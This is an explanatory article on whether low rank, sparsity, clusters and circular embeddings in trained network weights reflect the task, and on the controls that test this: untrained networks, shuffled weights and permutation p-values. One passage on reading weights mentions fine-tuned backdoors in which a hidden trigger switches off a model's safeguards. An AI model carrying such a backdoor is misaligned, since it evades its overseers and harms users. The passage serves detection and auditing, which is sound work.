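# Whether simple structure in neural network weights reflects the task: rival causes and the controls that separate them

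## What it means for structure in weights to reflect the task

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in matrices. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs are mostly right. Trained weights often have simple structure, meaning a pattern that makes it possible to describe them more briefly than by listing every value. A matrix may have only a few effective dimensions, or most of its entries may be zero. Neurons may fall into clusters with nearly the same weights, and the vectors that represent numbers or months may lie on a circle.

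A simple pattern in a network's weights is sometimes a trace of the method by which the network solves its task, which is the relation between inputs and correct outputs that training rewards. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, often interpret such patterns this way. But networks also acquire much the same patterns from their architecture, their random initial weights, the inputs alone and the training procedure. Even a pattern that the task did produce may play no part in the finished network's computation.

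### Weights, training and rank

Most networks consist of layers. A layer multiplies a list of numbers (a vector) by a weight matrix, then applies a simple fixed function to each number in the result, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Each final number is the output of one neuron, and one row of the matrix holds that neuron's weights. In a language model, another matrix, the embedding, converts each word into a vector before the first layer.

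Take a layer with three inputs and three neurons:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&4&4\\1&2&2\\2&4&4\end{pmatrix}$$

It has nine entries, but every row is a multiple of (1, 2, 2), so one row and three multipliers describe all of it. Singular value decomposition finds this kind of economy in any matrix. It writes the matrix as a sum,

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top,$$

where the $v_i$ are perpendicular directions of length one among the inputs, the $u_i$ are the same among the outputs, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the link between the two. The example needs a single term, with $\sigma=9$, $v=(1,2,2)/3$ and $u=(2,1,2)/3$. Multiplying by $W$ takes the part of an input that lies along $v$, scales it by 9 and lays the result along $u$. An input perpendicular to $v$, such as (2, −1, 0), comes out as zero. The rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values that are not zero,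 here one, and the full list of singular values is its spectrum.

In real weight matrices, almost no singular value is exactly zero. Changing the top left entry from 2 to 2.01 raises the rank to two, although the second singular value is only about 0.007. Researchers therefore count only the singular values above some threshold, and every claim of low rank depends on one, even if it is unstated. In *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022) divide each matrix by its norm (its overall size) and count the singular values above 0.001. By that count, the altered matrix still has rank one.

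Training needs a loss, a single number for how wrong the outputs are on average. Gradient descent works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The stochastic version, SGD, does this with a small batch of examples at a time. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step as well. For one weight matrix and one example per step, the rule is

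$$W_{t+1}=(1-2\mu\lambda)\,W_t-\mu\,\delta_t x_t^\top .$$

Here $\mu$ is the learning rate (the step size), $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay, $x_t$ is the vector that enters the layer, and $\delta_t$ is the error signal, which measures how the loss would change if each of the layer's outputs changed before the fixed function is applied. The product $\delta_t x_t^\top$ is a rank-one matrix like the example above, since every row is a multiple of $x_t$. Other optimisers rescale the updates, so the formula is exact only for plain SGD, but it is a good guide to where structure can enter the weights.

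### Four sources of structure

Under the update rule, the trained matrix is the sum of the initial matrix, shrunk by weight decay, and one rank-one term for every example processed during training.

A network's architecture and initial weights are set before it sees any training examples. The architecture fixes the shape of each matrix and the connections between layers. The trained weights are the sum of the random initial weights and the training updates, and without weight decay the initial weights stay in that sum at full strength. Even untrained networks can look well organised. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), a study of tiny networks, found higher-order patterns of linked neurons in both trained and untrained networks, so it does not treat the size of such a pattern as proof of learning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish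 Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) that transformers (the architecture behind current language models) with random weights can also yield interpretable-looking features.

Each update adds some multiple of the input $x_t$ to every row of the first layer's weight matrix, whatever the correct answer was. The first layer should therefore pick up the directions in which the inputs vary most, even when the labels are random, and it does. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved this alignment for normally distributed inputs with random labels, whatever the learning rate or number of labels. They then observed it on natural images, with both random and real labels.

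Text has regularities of its own. For example, how often two months occur near each other depends mostly on the interval between them. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves that, when this holds, word vectors learned from such counts alone must vary as sines and cosines of each month's position in the calendar, which puts the months on a circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the result to other symmetries, including those that relate the major and minor chords.

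The training procedure covers $\mu$, $\lambda$, the batch size and any constraint that the experimenter adds. Weight decay keeps shrinking the contribution of old updates, so the matrix ends up close to the sum of its recent ones, and in a plain layer a batch of $B$ examples contributes a rank of at most $B$. Galanti and colleagues use this to derive a bound on rank that makes no assumptions about the data. The bound doesn't grow with the size of the network, though they concede that it need not be small. For ReLU networks, Chen, Yi and Yang (2024) prove in *Towards Better Generalization* that sufficient training with SGD and weight decay leaves a weight matrix of approximately rank two. Experimenters can also impose sparsity directly. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they force the vast majority of weights to zero during training, so the sparsity itself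 is not evidence about the task, although which weights stay nonzero may be.

The task's target outputs appear in the formula only through $\delta_t$. Structure that probably reflects the task appears in networks that judge whether the parts of an input are the same or different. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) describes neurons with a positive effect on the output whose weights repeat one pattern across the parts, and neurons with a negative effect whose weights hold opposite patterns. This arrangement is hard to explain except by the comparison. Yet it formed only in the "rich" regime, in which training moves the hidden weights a long way. Networks trained on the same task in the "lazy" regime, where those weights barely move, had no discernible structure.

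The effects of the four sources can't simply be added together, because the error signal $\delta_t$ depends on the inputs and on all the other weights, and a structure may need both a particular task and a particular training procedure. The useful question is which source, if changed alone, would make the structure disappear. This is hard to test in language models because the target is the next word of the same text that supplies the inputs, so changing one changes the other.

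### Origin and use

Structure that matters is usually called "task-relevant", but the term covers two properties that need different experiments. A structure has a task-dependent origin if it would not have formed had the target outputs been different. Testing this requires another training run. A structure has functional use if the network's performance on the task depends on it, which can be tested by intervening on the trained network, for example through ablation, which removes or replaces a part to see how the output changes.

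Naomi Saphra used examples from biology in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) to argue that a structure may have no current function. The human tailbone had a function once and has lost it, while much of our DNA accumulated without ever affecting the body. Someone who studies only the finished animal will be tempted to invent a purpose for such features, as will someone who studies only the finished network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between information that an observer can recover from a network and information that the network's later computations use. Their distinction applies to the finished network and does not address how its structure arose.

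Crossing the two properties gives four cases.

| | Performance depends on it | Performance does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Formed because of the target outputs** | Circular number embeddings in a network trained on modular addition | Class-selective neurons in the earlier layers of an image classifier |
| **Would have formed, or was there, anyway** | Random initial features that trained embeddings exploit | Low rank that weight decay produces (disputed) |

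Modular addition is addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock. The training examples are a random portion of all possible pairs of numbers, so the inputs contain no information about the numbers' order, which comes only from the sums. If the embeddings of the numbers form circles, the sums are by far the most likely source. A network that adds numbers by adding angles would also need a circle.

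A task can produce structure that the finished network doesn't need. The best example is a neuron that responds mainly to one class of image. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) call such neurons in early and intermediate layers vestiges of the first few passes through the data. The network still needs the class-selective neurons in its last group of layers.

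Conversely, a network's performance can depend entirely on weights that the task did not shape. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze a transformer's middle layers at their random initial values and trained only the input and output embeddings. With vectors of length 1,024, the network reached 100% accuracy on unseen modular additions. With vectors of length 16, it reached only 1.3%, while a fully trained network of that size scored 97.2%. A wide random network seems to contain enough accidental computation that training can find an encoding of the numbers on which the random layers happen to add correctly.

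Low rank is the least certain case. Galanti and colleagues found that it had only a marginal effect on how well networks handle new data, while Chen and colleagues derive better error bounds from it and report numerical evidence of better performance. "Low rank" can also refer either to the small number of strong directions in a matrix or to those particular directions. Weight decay may explain why there are few, and the network might do nearly as well with more. But deleting the strong directions would very likely make performance collapse, and their orientation depends on the error signals and hence on the targets. A claim that a structure is or isn't task-relevant needs to specify which of these senses it uses, because the same matrix can otherwise be cited as evidence for both answers.

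Structure is incidental if it lacks a task-dependent origin, a functional use, or both. Calling structure "incidental" is of little help without saying which is missing. Both properties also come in degrees. For example, if the same circle formed for modular addition and modular subtraction, it would depend on the target being modular arithmetic, but not on its being addition.

### Why readers of weights need the difference

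Developers often release a model's weights but withhold its training data, so some researchers hope to predict what the model will do from its weights. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract a language model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights and decompose the difference. They report that the top singular vectors of the difference correspond to newly acquired behaviours, including backdoors, in which a hidden trigger switches off the model's safeguards.

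Subtracting the original model's weights is already a control, because it cancels whatever the original model brought with it. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the raw weights instead, their method worked well on some models and hardly at all on others. But the subtraction doesn't cancel structure imposed by the training method. Some of their test models were further trained with a method that permits only low-rank changes. In those models, the difference is low-rank because of the training method, and only its directions can be evidence about behaviour.

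The evidence needed about structure in weights depends on what someone wants to predict. Suppose an auditor finds the months arranged in a circle in a model's embeddings. If the circle comes from the statistics of text, any model trained on similar text should have it, so the auditor learns almost nothing about whether this one was trained to do calendar arithmetic. The model might still use the circle for that purpose; Karkada and colleagues cite work suggesting that circles could help with questions like which month comes five months after November. The auditor needs evidence of the circle's origin to learn what training rewarded. Whether deleting the circle would disable an ability depends on how the model uses it, so predicting that requires evidence of use, and the circle's origin hardly matters.

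The strength of a pattern is a poor guide to whether it reflects the task. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a network that learned to report two features of its input, one easy and one hard, and got both right on every unseen example. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in the activity of the layer before the output, and the hard one for around 5%. An analyst who kept only the strongest directions would have missed the hard feature. This result is about activity rather than weights, but there is no obvious reason why large singular values should be a safer guide.

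Researchers can start with how a weight is used instead of with a visible pattern. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ablated single weights, noted which texts the model's predictions changed on, and had a language model write a short description of those texts and check it on new ones. In sparse transformers, 12 to 31% of the weights passed this check. That is decent evidence about what those weights are for, but not about how they came to have that function. Zhong and Andreas argue that if random layers can perform addition, inspecting parameter matrices without looking at behaviour on natural data may be fundamentally limited as a way to find out what a network has learned.

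### Computation or data structure

The general problem is still open. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) list it as "Differentiating Between Computation and Data Structure" in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a position paper on why AI research should study training and not only finished models. They note that some interpretability methods give plausible results on untrained networks, and ask which structures are surface patterns of the input, which reveal how the model processes that input, and which exist mainly in researchers' minds.

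The question of whether structure reflects the task also applies to hidden representations, the vectors that layers pass on. A hidden representation is computed from both weights and an input, so patterns in the input show up in it even when the weights are random. Initial weights don't depend on the data, which affects weights only through training updates. Comparison with an untrained network can therefore expose data structure in representations, but detecting it in weights requires a different comparison. Even with the right comparison, it may be unclear what to look for, because it is not settled which properties of a dataset shape what a network learns. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists this among its open directions.

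The worry that a pattern comes from researchers' minds rather than the network also applies to weights. Someone who projects a large matrix onto enough pairs of directions will eventually see something like a circle, even if the matrix is pure noise. To guard against this, researchers can compare the value measured in the trained network with a null distribution, which is the set of values that the same measurement takes over many comparison matrices or networks.

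### The order of the controls

A control is a comparison network or matrix that keeps every suspected cause of a structure except one. Whatever the trained network and its control have in common cannot explain a difference between them. The controls below are in rough order of how much compute they need, starting with the least. The first three need no new training run, provided that someone kept the initial weights or can draw new ones in the same way. Ablation also needs little compute, but it comes last because it is the only control here that gives evidence about whether the network uses the structure.

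| Control | Rival cause it removes |
|---|---|
| Untrained network of the same architecture | Architecture and initial weights |
| Shuffled copies of the trained weights | The individual values of the weights, apart from their arrangement |
| Random-matrix theory, which gives the spectrum expected of noise | Chance, for a matrix of that shape |
| Retraining on random labels or a changed target | Input data, together with whatever the training procedure does regardless of the target |
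| Altered text statistics, for language models | Regularities of the text that would produce the structure in any model |
| A different optimiser, or different weight decay | Training procedure |
| Ablation in the finished network | None of the four sources; it tests functional use |

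## Comparing the trained network with an untrained one

If an untrained network of the same architecture shows a pattern as strongly as the trained network does, there is no need to credit training with the pattern, let alone the task. The procedure is:

1. Choose a number, $T$, that measures the structure, such as the share of a matrix's strength that lies in its two largest singular values, and compute it for the trained network.
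2. Keep the architecture and draw fresh initial weights by the same random recipe that the original run used.
3. Run the whole analysis on the new network, including every search and fit that led to the pattern, and record $T$ again.
4. Repeat with new draws, and see where the trained network's value falls among the values from the untrained ones.

The third step is easy to get wrong. Suppose someone fits a linear map from a model's embeddings to the plane and finds that it puts the twelve months on a perfect circle, in calendar order. Such a map exists for any twelve vectors that are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), and random vectors with twelve or more dimensions almost always are. Refitting the map to untrained embeddings therefore gives an equally perfect circle. Reusing the old map on them would scatter the months, wrongly suggesting that the circle came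 from training.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sets out the comparison as a hypothesis test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time, which did not correct for the number of brain regions tested, found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions. In the version for networks, the null hypothesis is that random computation produced the result. If $B$ untrained networks give the values $T_1,\dots,T_B$ and the trained network gives $T_{\text{obs}}$, then

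$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

If 3 out of 100 untrained networks equal or beat the trained one, $\hat p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the trained network as one more draw. This ensures that, when the null hypothesis is true, $\hat p$ is 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time, however few draws there are. The smallest possible $\hat p$ is 0.048 with 20 draws and 0.0099 with 100. An analyst who tests twelve layers, and divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by twelve to account for the multiple tests, needs at least 239 draws to be able to reach the new threshold.

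Comparison with an untrained network is often too easy a test when researchers read the weights directly. Initial weights are mostly independent random numbers, so nearly any noticeable regularity in a trained matrix will be stronger than in the untrained one. The comparison is more demanding when the architecture imposes a pattern, when the analysis is flexible enough to find patterns in noise, or when researchers study a network through its activations, the values that its layers compute from an input. Nearly all the published tests below use activations.

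### Choosing the untrained network

"Untrained" can mean several things, and some useful comparison networks are partly trained. In the table, a block is a group of layers that the architecture repeats, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training.

| Comparison network | Question |
|---|---|
| Fresh initial weights throughout | Are the architecture and initialisation enough to produce the structure? |
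| Random weights with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Does the structure need more than the scale that training gave each matrix? |
| Trained embeddings, random weights elsewhere | Is the structure already in the embeddings? |
| Trained network with one block re-initialised | Does the structure depend on what that block learned? |
| Checkpoint from early in training | Had the structure formed by then? |

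Matching the scale matters because training changes the size of weights as well as their arrangement. If an analyst counts the singular values above 0.1, weight decay can push some below that threshold without changing their proportions. The trained matrix will then seem to have a lower rank than its initial version only because its weights are smaller. Scale-matched draws rule out this explanation, but they take two numbers per matrix from the trained network, so they hide any effect the task had on scale. They also don't reproduce a handful of unusually large weights, which shuffled copies of the trained matrix would keep.

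*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested methods for making saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's output. It replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer down until no trained weights were left, or one layer at a time. A map that explains the classifier should change when the weights do. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed this test, but maps from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. Guided Backprop's maps also looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, which involves no training.

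Two other methods in that study passed or failed depending on how one compared the maps. The outline of a bird was still visible in the maps after several blocks had random weights, and a rank correlation that ignored the signs of the values stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Taking absolute values of the weights before measuring $T$ could hide a real difference in the same way. Researchers still use the check, for example on a new image classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), although *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the version that starts from the output layer.

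### Probes on random language models

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. Researchers usually compare its performance with that of guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* instead compares probes on trained models with probes on 100 randomised copies. Under this comparison, much of the apparently strong evidence shrinks or disappears.

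One experiment tested whether probes could classify film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer of the trained model did better than chance, with a large effect size, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on copies with random weights. This doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. The activations were averaged over each of 1,000 texts, and a probe can probably do well on such averages by picking up words like "awful", which have distinct vectors even in a random network. The effect size relative to the random copies also trended clearly upward in the later layers, so a larger sample might have shown a difference.

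A second set of probes tested for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. The middle layers of BERT did beat the random copies on this task, but by much less than they beat the usual baseline of always giving the most common answer. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it can be inferred from each word's identity and remains after passing through random layers. Comparison with random copies measures how much the trained layers add to this information.

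In the third experiment, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, an open language model, on the place names. This time the random copies kept the trained embeddings. The score was $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations above random guessing. Passing them through random blocks lowered $R^2$ to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the gap was around 25 standard deviations.

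The gap in $R^2$ is a better guide to how much geography the blocks add than the figure of 25 standard deviations, which also depends on how much the random copies vary among themselves. That gap is modest. Most of the readable geography was in the embeddings before any block had run. Every copy in this experiment kept the trained embeddings, so the comparison can separate what the blocks learned from what the embeddings already contained, but it can't show where the geography in the embeddings came from.

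### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A probe can only find a property that someone thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders search for features without a list. The motivation is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because networks represent more features than they have neurons. On this hypothesis, each activation vector is a sum of a few directions out of a large stock, with one direction per feature. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to recover the stock. It computes

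$$z=f(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $x$ is the activation vector and $z$ is a much longer list of numbers, called latents. The function $f$ sets most of the latents to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one latent, so $\hat x$ rebuilds $x$ from the few directions whose latents are active. Training minimises

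$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1,$$

which penalises bad reconstructions and, through the sum of the latents' sizes, heavy use of latents. Some versions drop the penalty and simply allow only the $k$ largest latents to be active.

To find out what a latent stands for, researchers usually use automatic interpretability scoring. They give a language model some texts that activate the latent, ask it for a description, and score the description by how well it predicts the latent's activity on other examples.

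The matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ belong to the autoencoder, and the network under study supplies only activations, so an interpretable latent is only indirect evidence about that network's weights. Heap and colleagues argue that structure in the text should survive random weights. Suppose an input is a sum of a few feature directions, $x=Ds$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $s$ are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx=(WD)s$, so the same few features are active in new directions, even if $W$ is random. In toy experiments, small random networks seemed to make their inputs even sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving sparse structure or creating it matters more in transformers.

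For their main experiment, they trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used four versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- the model's own initial weights, which the developers of Pythia have released;
- random weights with the mean and variance of each trained matrix;
- the same scale-matched random weights, but with the trained embeddings kept.

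As a noise control, they also fed the trained model a new random vector every time a token (a word or piece of a word) appeared, so no token had a consistent embedding. For 100 latents from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description and then tried to tell correctly highlighted tokens from wrongly highlighted ones. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a correct example ranks above an incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgment.

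In the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. The randomised versions' reconstruction quality was also broadly closer to the trained model's than to the noise control's. The scale-matched random models resembled the trained model more than the real initial weights did. Heap and colleagues tentatively attribute this to differences in the size of the weights. The gap in interpretability scores was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues (2023) that such scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers well.

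The two kinds of model did differ in how many distinct tokens activated a latent. In trained models, latents responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers. In the random models, latents mostly responded to one token or a few, whatever the depth. For example, a latent from layer 20 of a fully randomised model was most active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Describing such a latent doesn't require understanding the network, because the random layers have only kept one token distinguishable from the others. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

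Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't prove learned computation, but they tested only one family of models and don't claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained transformers. A different method can clearly separate trained networks from untrained ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features directly in the dimensions of the activation vectors, without an autoencoder. Features scored 0.80 in the trained Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.61 in an untrained copy, where 0.5 is chance. The scores were 0.76 and 0.60 for Gemma 3-4B, and 0.84 and 0.68 for Mistral 7B. Out of 175 candidate features, none reached the threshold of 0.75 in the untrained Qwen or Gemma, and 11 did in the untrained Mistral. The paper used only one random draw per model, so these comparisons have no null distribution, but the gaps are large. It attributes the random models' above-chance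 scores to similarities between input embeddings that survive random layers, much as Heap and colleagues would expect.

### Randomising the autoencoder instead

Interpretable latents might also come more from the autoencoder's size and flexibility than from the activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using a trained language model but randomising parts of the autoencoder. One baseline fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and another fixed the encoder's. A third, "soft-frozen" baseline let each decoder direction change during training but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. Most of the figures come from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

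The baselines perform about as well as fully trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about something, such as a city, without altering other facts about it.

The match depends heavily on the soft-frozen baseline, which is only partly random. With a cosine limit of 0.8, training can still turn each direction by about 37 degrees and determine up to 36% of its squared length. The strictly frozen baselines did noticeably worse on two of the measures. In one comparison, the fully trained autoencoder explained 85% of the variance in the activations and the soft-frozen one 79%, but freezing the decoder or the encoder outright cut this to around 60%. Causal editing scores fell from just above 0.7 to around 0.6. On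 single-latent probing, however, an autoencoder with entirely random decoder directions scored 0.70 at one setting, the same as the fully trained one. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some are likely to correlate with any given concept by chance. The study is therefore strong evidence against single-latent probing as a test of what an autoencoder has learned, but weaker evidence that the learning makes no difference.

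Good reconstruction was a poor guide to whether an autoencoder had found the true features, even when those features were known. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tried explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%. They present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not of sparse autoencoders as such, and suggest that if a new design clearly beat their baselines, that would be better evidence that it finds real features.

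Some existing measures can distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares trained autoencoders for CLIP, a model that links images and text, with an untrained autoencoder and with random activations. Scores for how well latents match human annotations dropped sharply in both controls, while another interpretability score barely changed. Researchers could similarly test a measure of structure in weights on random matrices before applying it to a trained network.

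### When the trained network differs from the untrained one

A clear difference shows that training mattered, but not that the task did, because training introduces the inputs, the optimiser, the weight decay and the target outputs all at once. If weight decay reduces a matrix from full rank to low rank, no untrained network will have a similar spectrum, so $\hat p$ will be as small as the number of draws allows. The same might well have happened with random labels. The comparison would also show a clear difference for the alignment between first-layer weights and inputs, which Maennel and colleagues found even with random labels.

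An early checkpoint narrows down when a structure formed but not what caused it, because by the first checkpoint the network has already trained on both inputs and targets.

### When the two networks match

If a structure is equally strong in trained and untrained networks, training probably didn't create it, but the trained network may still rely on it. For example, the frozen random layers in Zhong and Andreas's transformer exactly match an untrained network's, yet the transformer could not have done modular addition without them.

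The same thing can happen in ordinary training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on synthetic pictures whose shape, texture and colour they could vary independently. Before any training, a linear probe could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a standard image classifier. Training the network to classify by colour can't improve on that score, so a comparison with the untrained network would show no difference at that layer, even though the task depends only on colour. On another set of pictures, large letters made up of small ones, the probe identified both the large and the small letter in the untrained network more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by guessing.

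Training made features that were useful for the task easier to read, unless they were already as easy to read as possible. It made irrelevant features harder to read but did not erase them. When two features predicted the label equally well, the network favoured the one that had been easier to read before training. It favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture. Sometimes the other feature became harder to read than it had been in the untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly. In a separate experiment with lists of binary digits, networks relied more on an easy feature that was right 80% of the time than on a harder one that was right 90% of the time.

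Structure that is present at initialisation is, if anything, a good candidate for use by the trained network. Hermann and Lampinen suggest analysing untrained networks to predict, with little compute, which features a model might use. Their results concern activations and may not carry over to patterns in weights. Ablation can test whether a particular network uses such a structure, though redundant mechanisms in the network can complicate the test.

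Overall similarity to an untrained network is also a poor measure of how much the task mattered. Hermann and Lampinen compared networks by checking whether they treated the same pairs of images as alike. Networks trained on one task were more similar to untrained networks than to networks trained on a different task. Networks trained on the same task can also differ from each other more than untrained networks do. Two networks trained to recognise texture had a similarity of 0.41, while two untrained networks had a similarity of 0.62. Comparing a hundred untrained networks with a single trained one therefore gives a good estimate of the variation among untrained networks but no estimate of the variation among trained ones, which takes several training runs to measure.

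## Comparing the weights with shuffled copies of themselves

Training changes both the sizes of a layer's weights and their arrangement, meaning which neurons each weight connects. An untrained network differs from the trained one in both respects, so comparing them can't show whether a pattern depends on the sizes or the arrangement. Randomly shuffling the entries of the trained matrix isolates the arrangement, because the shuffled copy has the same mean, variance, number of zeros and few unusually large weights.

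The rank-one matrix used as an example in the first section shows what this destroys. One shuffle of its nine entries is

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2&1\\2&4&4\\4&2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The squares of the entries still add up to 81, and so do the squares of the singular values. But the rank has risen from one to three, which shows that the low rank depended on how the entries were arranged. Every shuffle has the same number of zeros, so this control can't test whether sparsity is meaningful.

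The null hypothesis is that every arrangement of the layer's values is equally likely. This is true of an ordinary untrained layer because its weights are drawn independently from a single distribution. The task can make the hypothesis false, but so can anything else that arranges the weights non-randomly.

### Measuring clusters of neurons

The fullest published case is *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021), which tests whether neurons fall into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. It represents each network as a graph whose nodes are the neurons, including the input pixels and the outputs. The edge between two neurons in adjacent layers has a strength equal to the absolute value of the weight that connects them. The graph ignores the signs of the weights and all biases. In convolutional networks, which slide small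 filters across an image, the nodes are channels (the outputs of single filters) instead of neurons.

Suppose $X_1,\dots,X_k$ are groups that together contain every node. The normalised cut, or n-cut, is

$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\operatorname{vol}(X_i)}.$$

The numerator is the total weight of the edges that leave group $X_i$. The denominator is the total edge weight at each node, summed over the nodes in the group. A low n-cut means the network is clusterable.

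Suppose a network has inputs $a$ and $b$, and neurons $c$ and $d$. The edges $a$–$c$ and $b$–$d$ have weight 3, and the edges $a$–$d$ and $b$–$c$ have weight 1. If the groups are $\{a,c\}$ and $\{b,d\}$, the edges between them have a total weight of 2. Each node's edges add up to 4, so each group has a volume of 8, and the n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. Suppose a shuffle then gives both of $a$'s edges weight 3. The best split into two groups now has an n-cut of 4/10 + 4/6, or about 1.07. But two of the six distinct arrangements of these weights have an n-cut of 0.5, so the original network would not look unusual however many times we shuffled it. Real layers have far too many arrangements for this to be a problem.

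Finding the best grouping exactly is infeasible for a large graph, so Filan and colleagues used an approximation called spectral clustering. Let $A$ be the matrix of edge weights and $D$ the diagonal matrix of each node's total edge weight. The method computes the $k$ eigenvectors of $D^{-1}(D-A)$ with the smallest eigenvalues. These give each node $k$ coordinates, and the standard k-means algorithm then groups nodes whose coordinates are close. In the example, the first eigenvector has the same value for every node. The second is +1 for $a$ and $c$ and −1 for $b$ and $d$, which gives the correct split.

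Filan and colleagues mostly used 12 groups, so the n-cut is at most 12. Dividing it by 12 gives the average share of a group's edge weight that crosses its boundary. In their untrained networks, that share was around 86%.

### What 50 shuffles can show

"Clusterability in Neural Networks" compares the n-cut of each trained network with the n-cuts of 50 copies, which are made by shuffling the weights in every layer and then clustered in the same way. The paper uses "absolute clusterability" to mean that a network's n-cut is low, and "relative clusterability" to mean that it is low compared with the n-cuts of the shuffled copies.

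Here, the formula for $\hat p$ from the previous section counts the shuffles whose n-cut is at or below the trained network's. With 50 shuffles, the smallest value it can give is (1 + 0)/(50 + 1), or about 0.0196, however strong the pattern. If the null hypothesis is true, this is also the chance that the trained network has the lowest n-cut of the 51 networks.

Leaving out the added 1 appears to remove the limit, because 0/50 is zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show why this is a mistake. With $m$ shuffles and a threshold of $\alpha$, the uncorrected version rejects a true null hypothesis with probability

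$$\frac{\lfloor m\alpha\rfloor+1}{m+1},$$

where $\lfloor m\alpha\rfloor$ is $m\alpha$ rounded down. This never falls below $1/(m+1)$. With 50 shuffles and a threshold of 0.001, the analyst would be wrong about 2% of the time, which is roughly 20 times the intended rate.

Fifty shuffles is also a slightly awkward number. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics*, a paper on detecting geographic clusters, recommends choosing the number of replicates, $m$, so that $\alpha(1+m)$ is an integer. For a threshold of $\alpha = 0.05$, $m$ could be 19, 99 or 999. With 50, the actual error rate is 2/51, or 3.9%. Fifty is too few for a stable p-value as well. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, which uses the same formula on protein structures, calculates that estimating a p-value near 0.05 with a standard error of 0.005 takes about 1,900 permutations.

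Training more networks can provide stronger evidence than adding more shuffles for the same effort. Under the null hypothesis, the chance that five independently trained networks each have a lower n-cut than all 50 of their own shuffles is $(1/51)^5$, or about 1 in 345 million.

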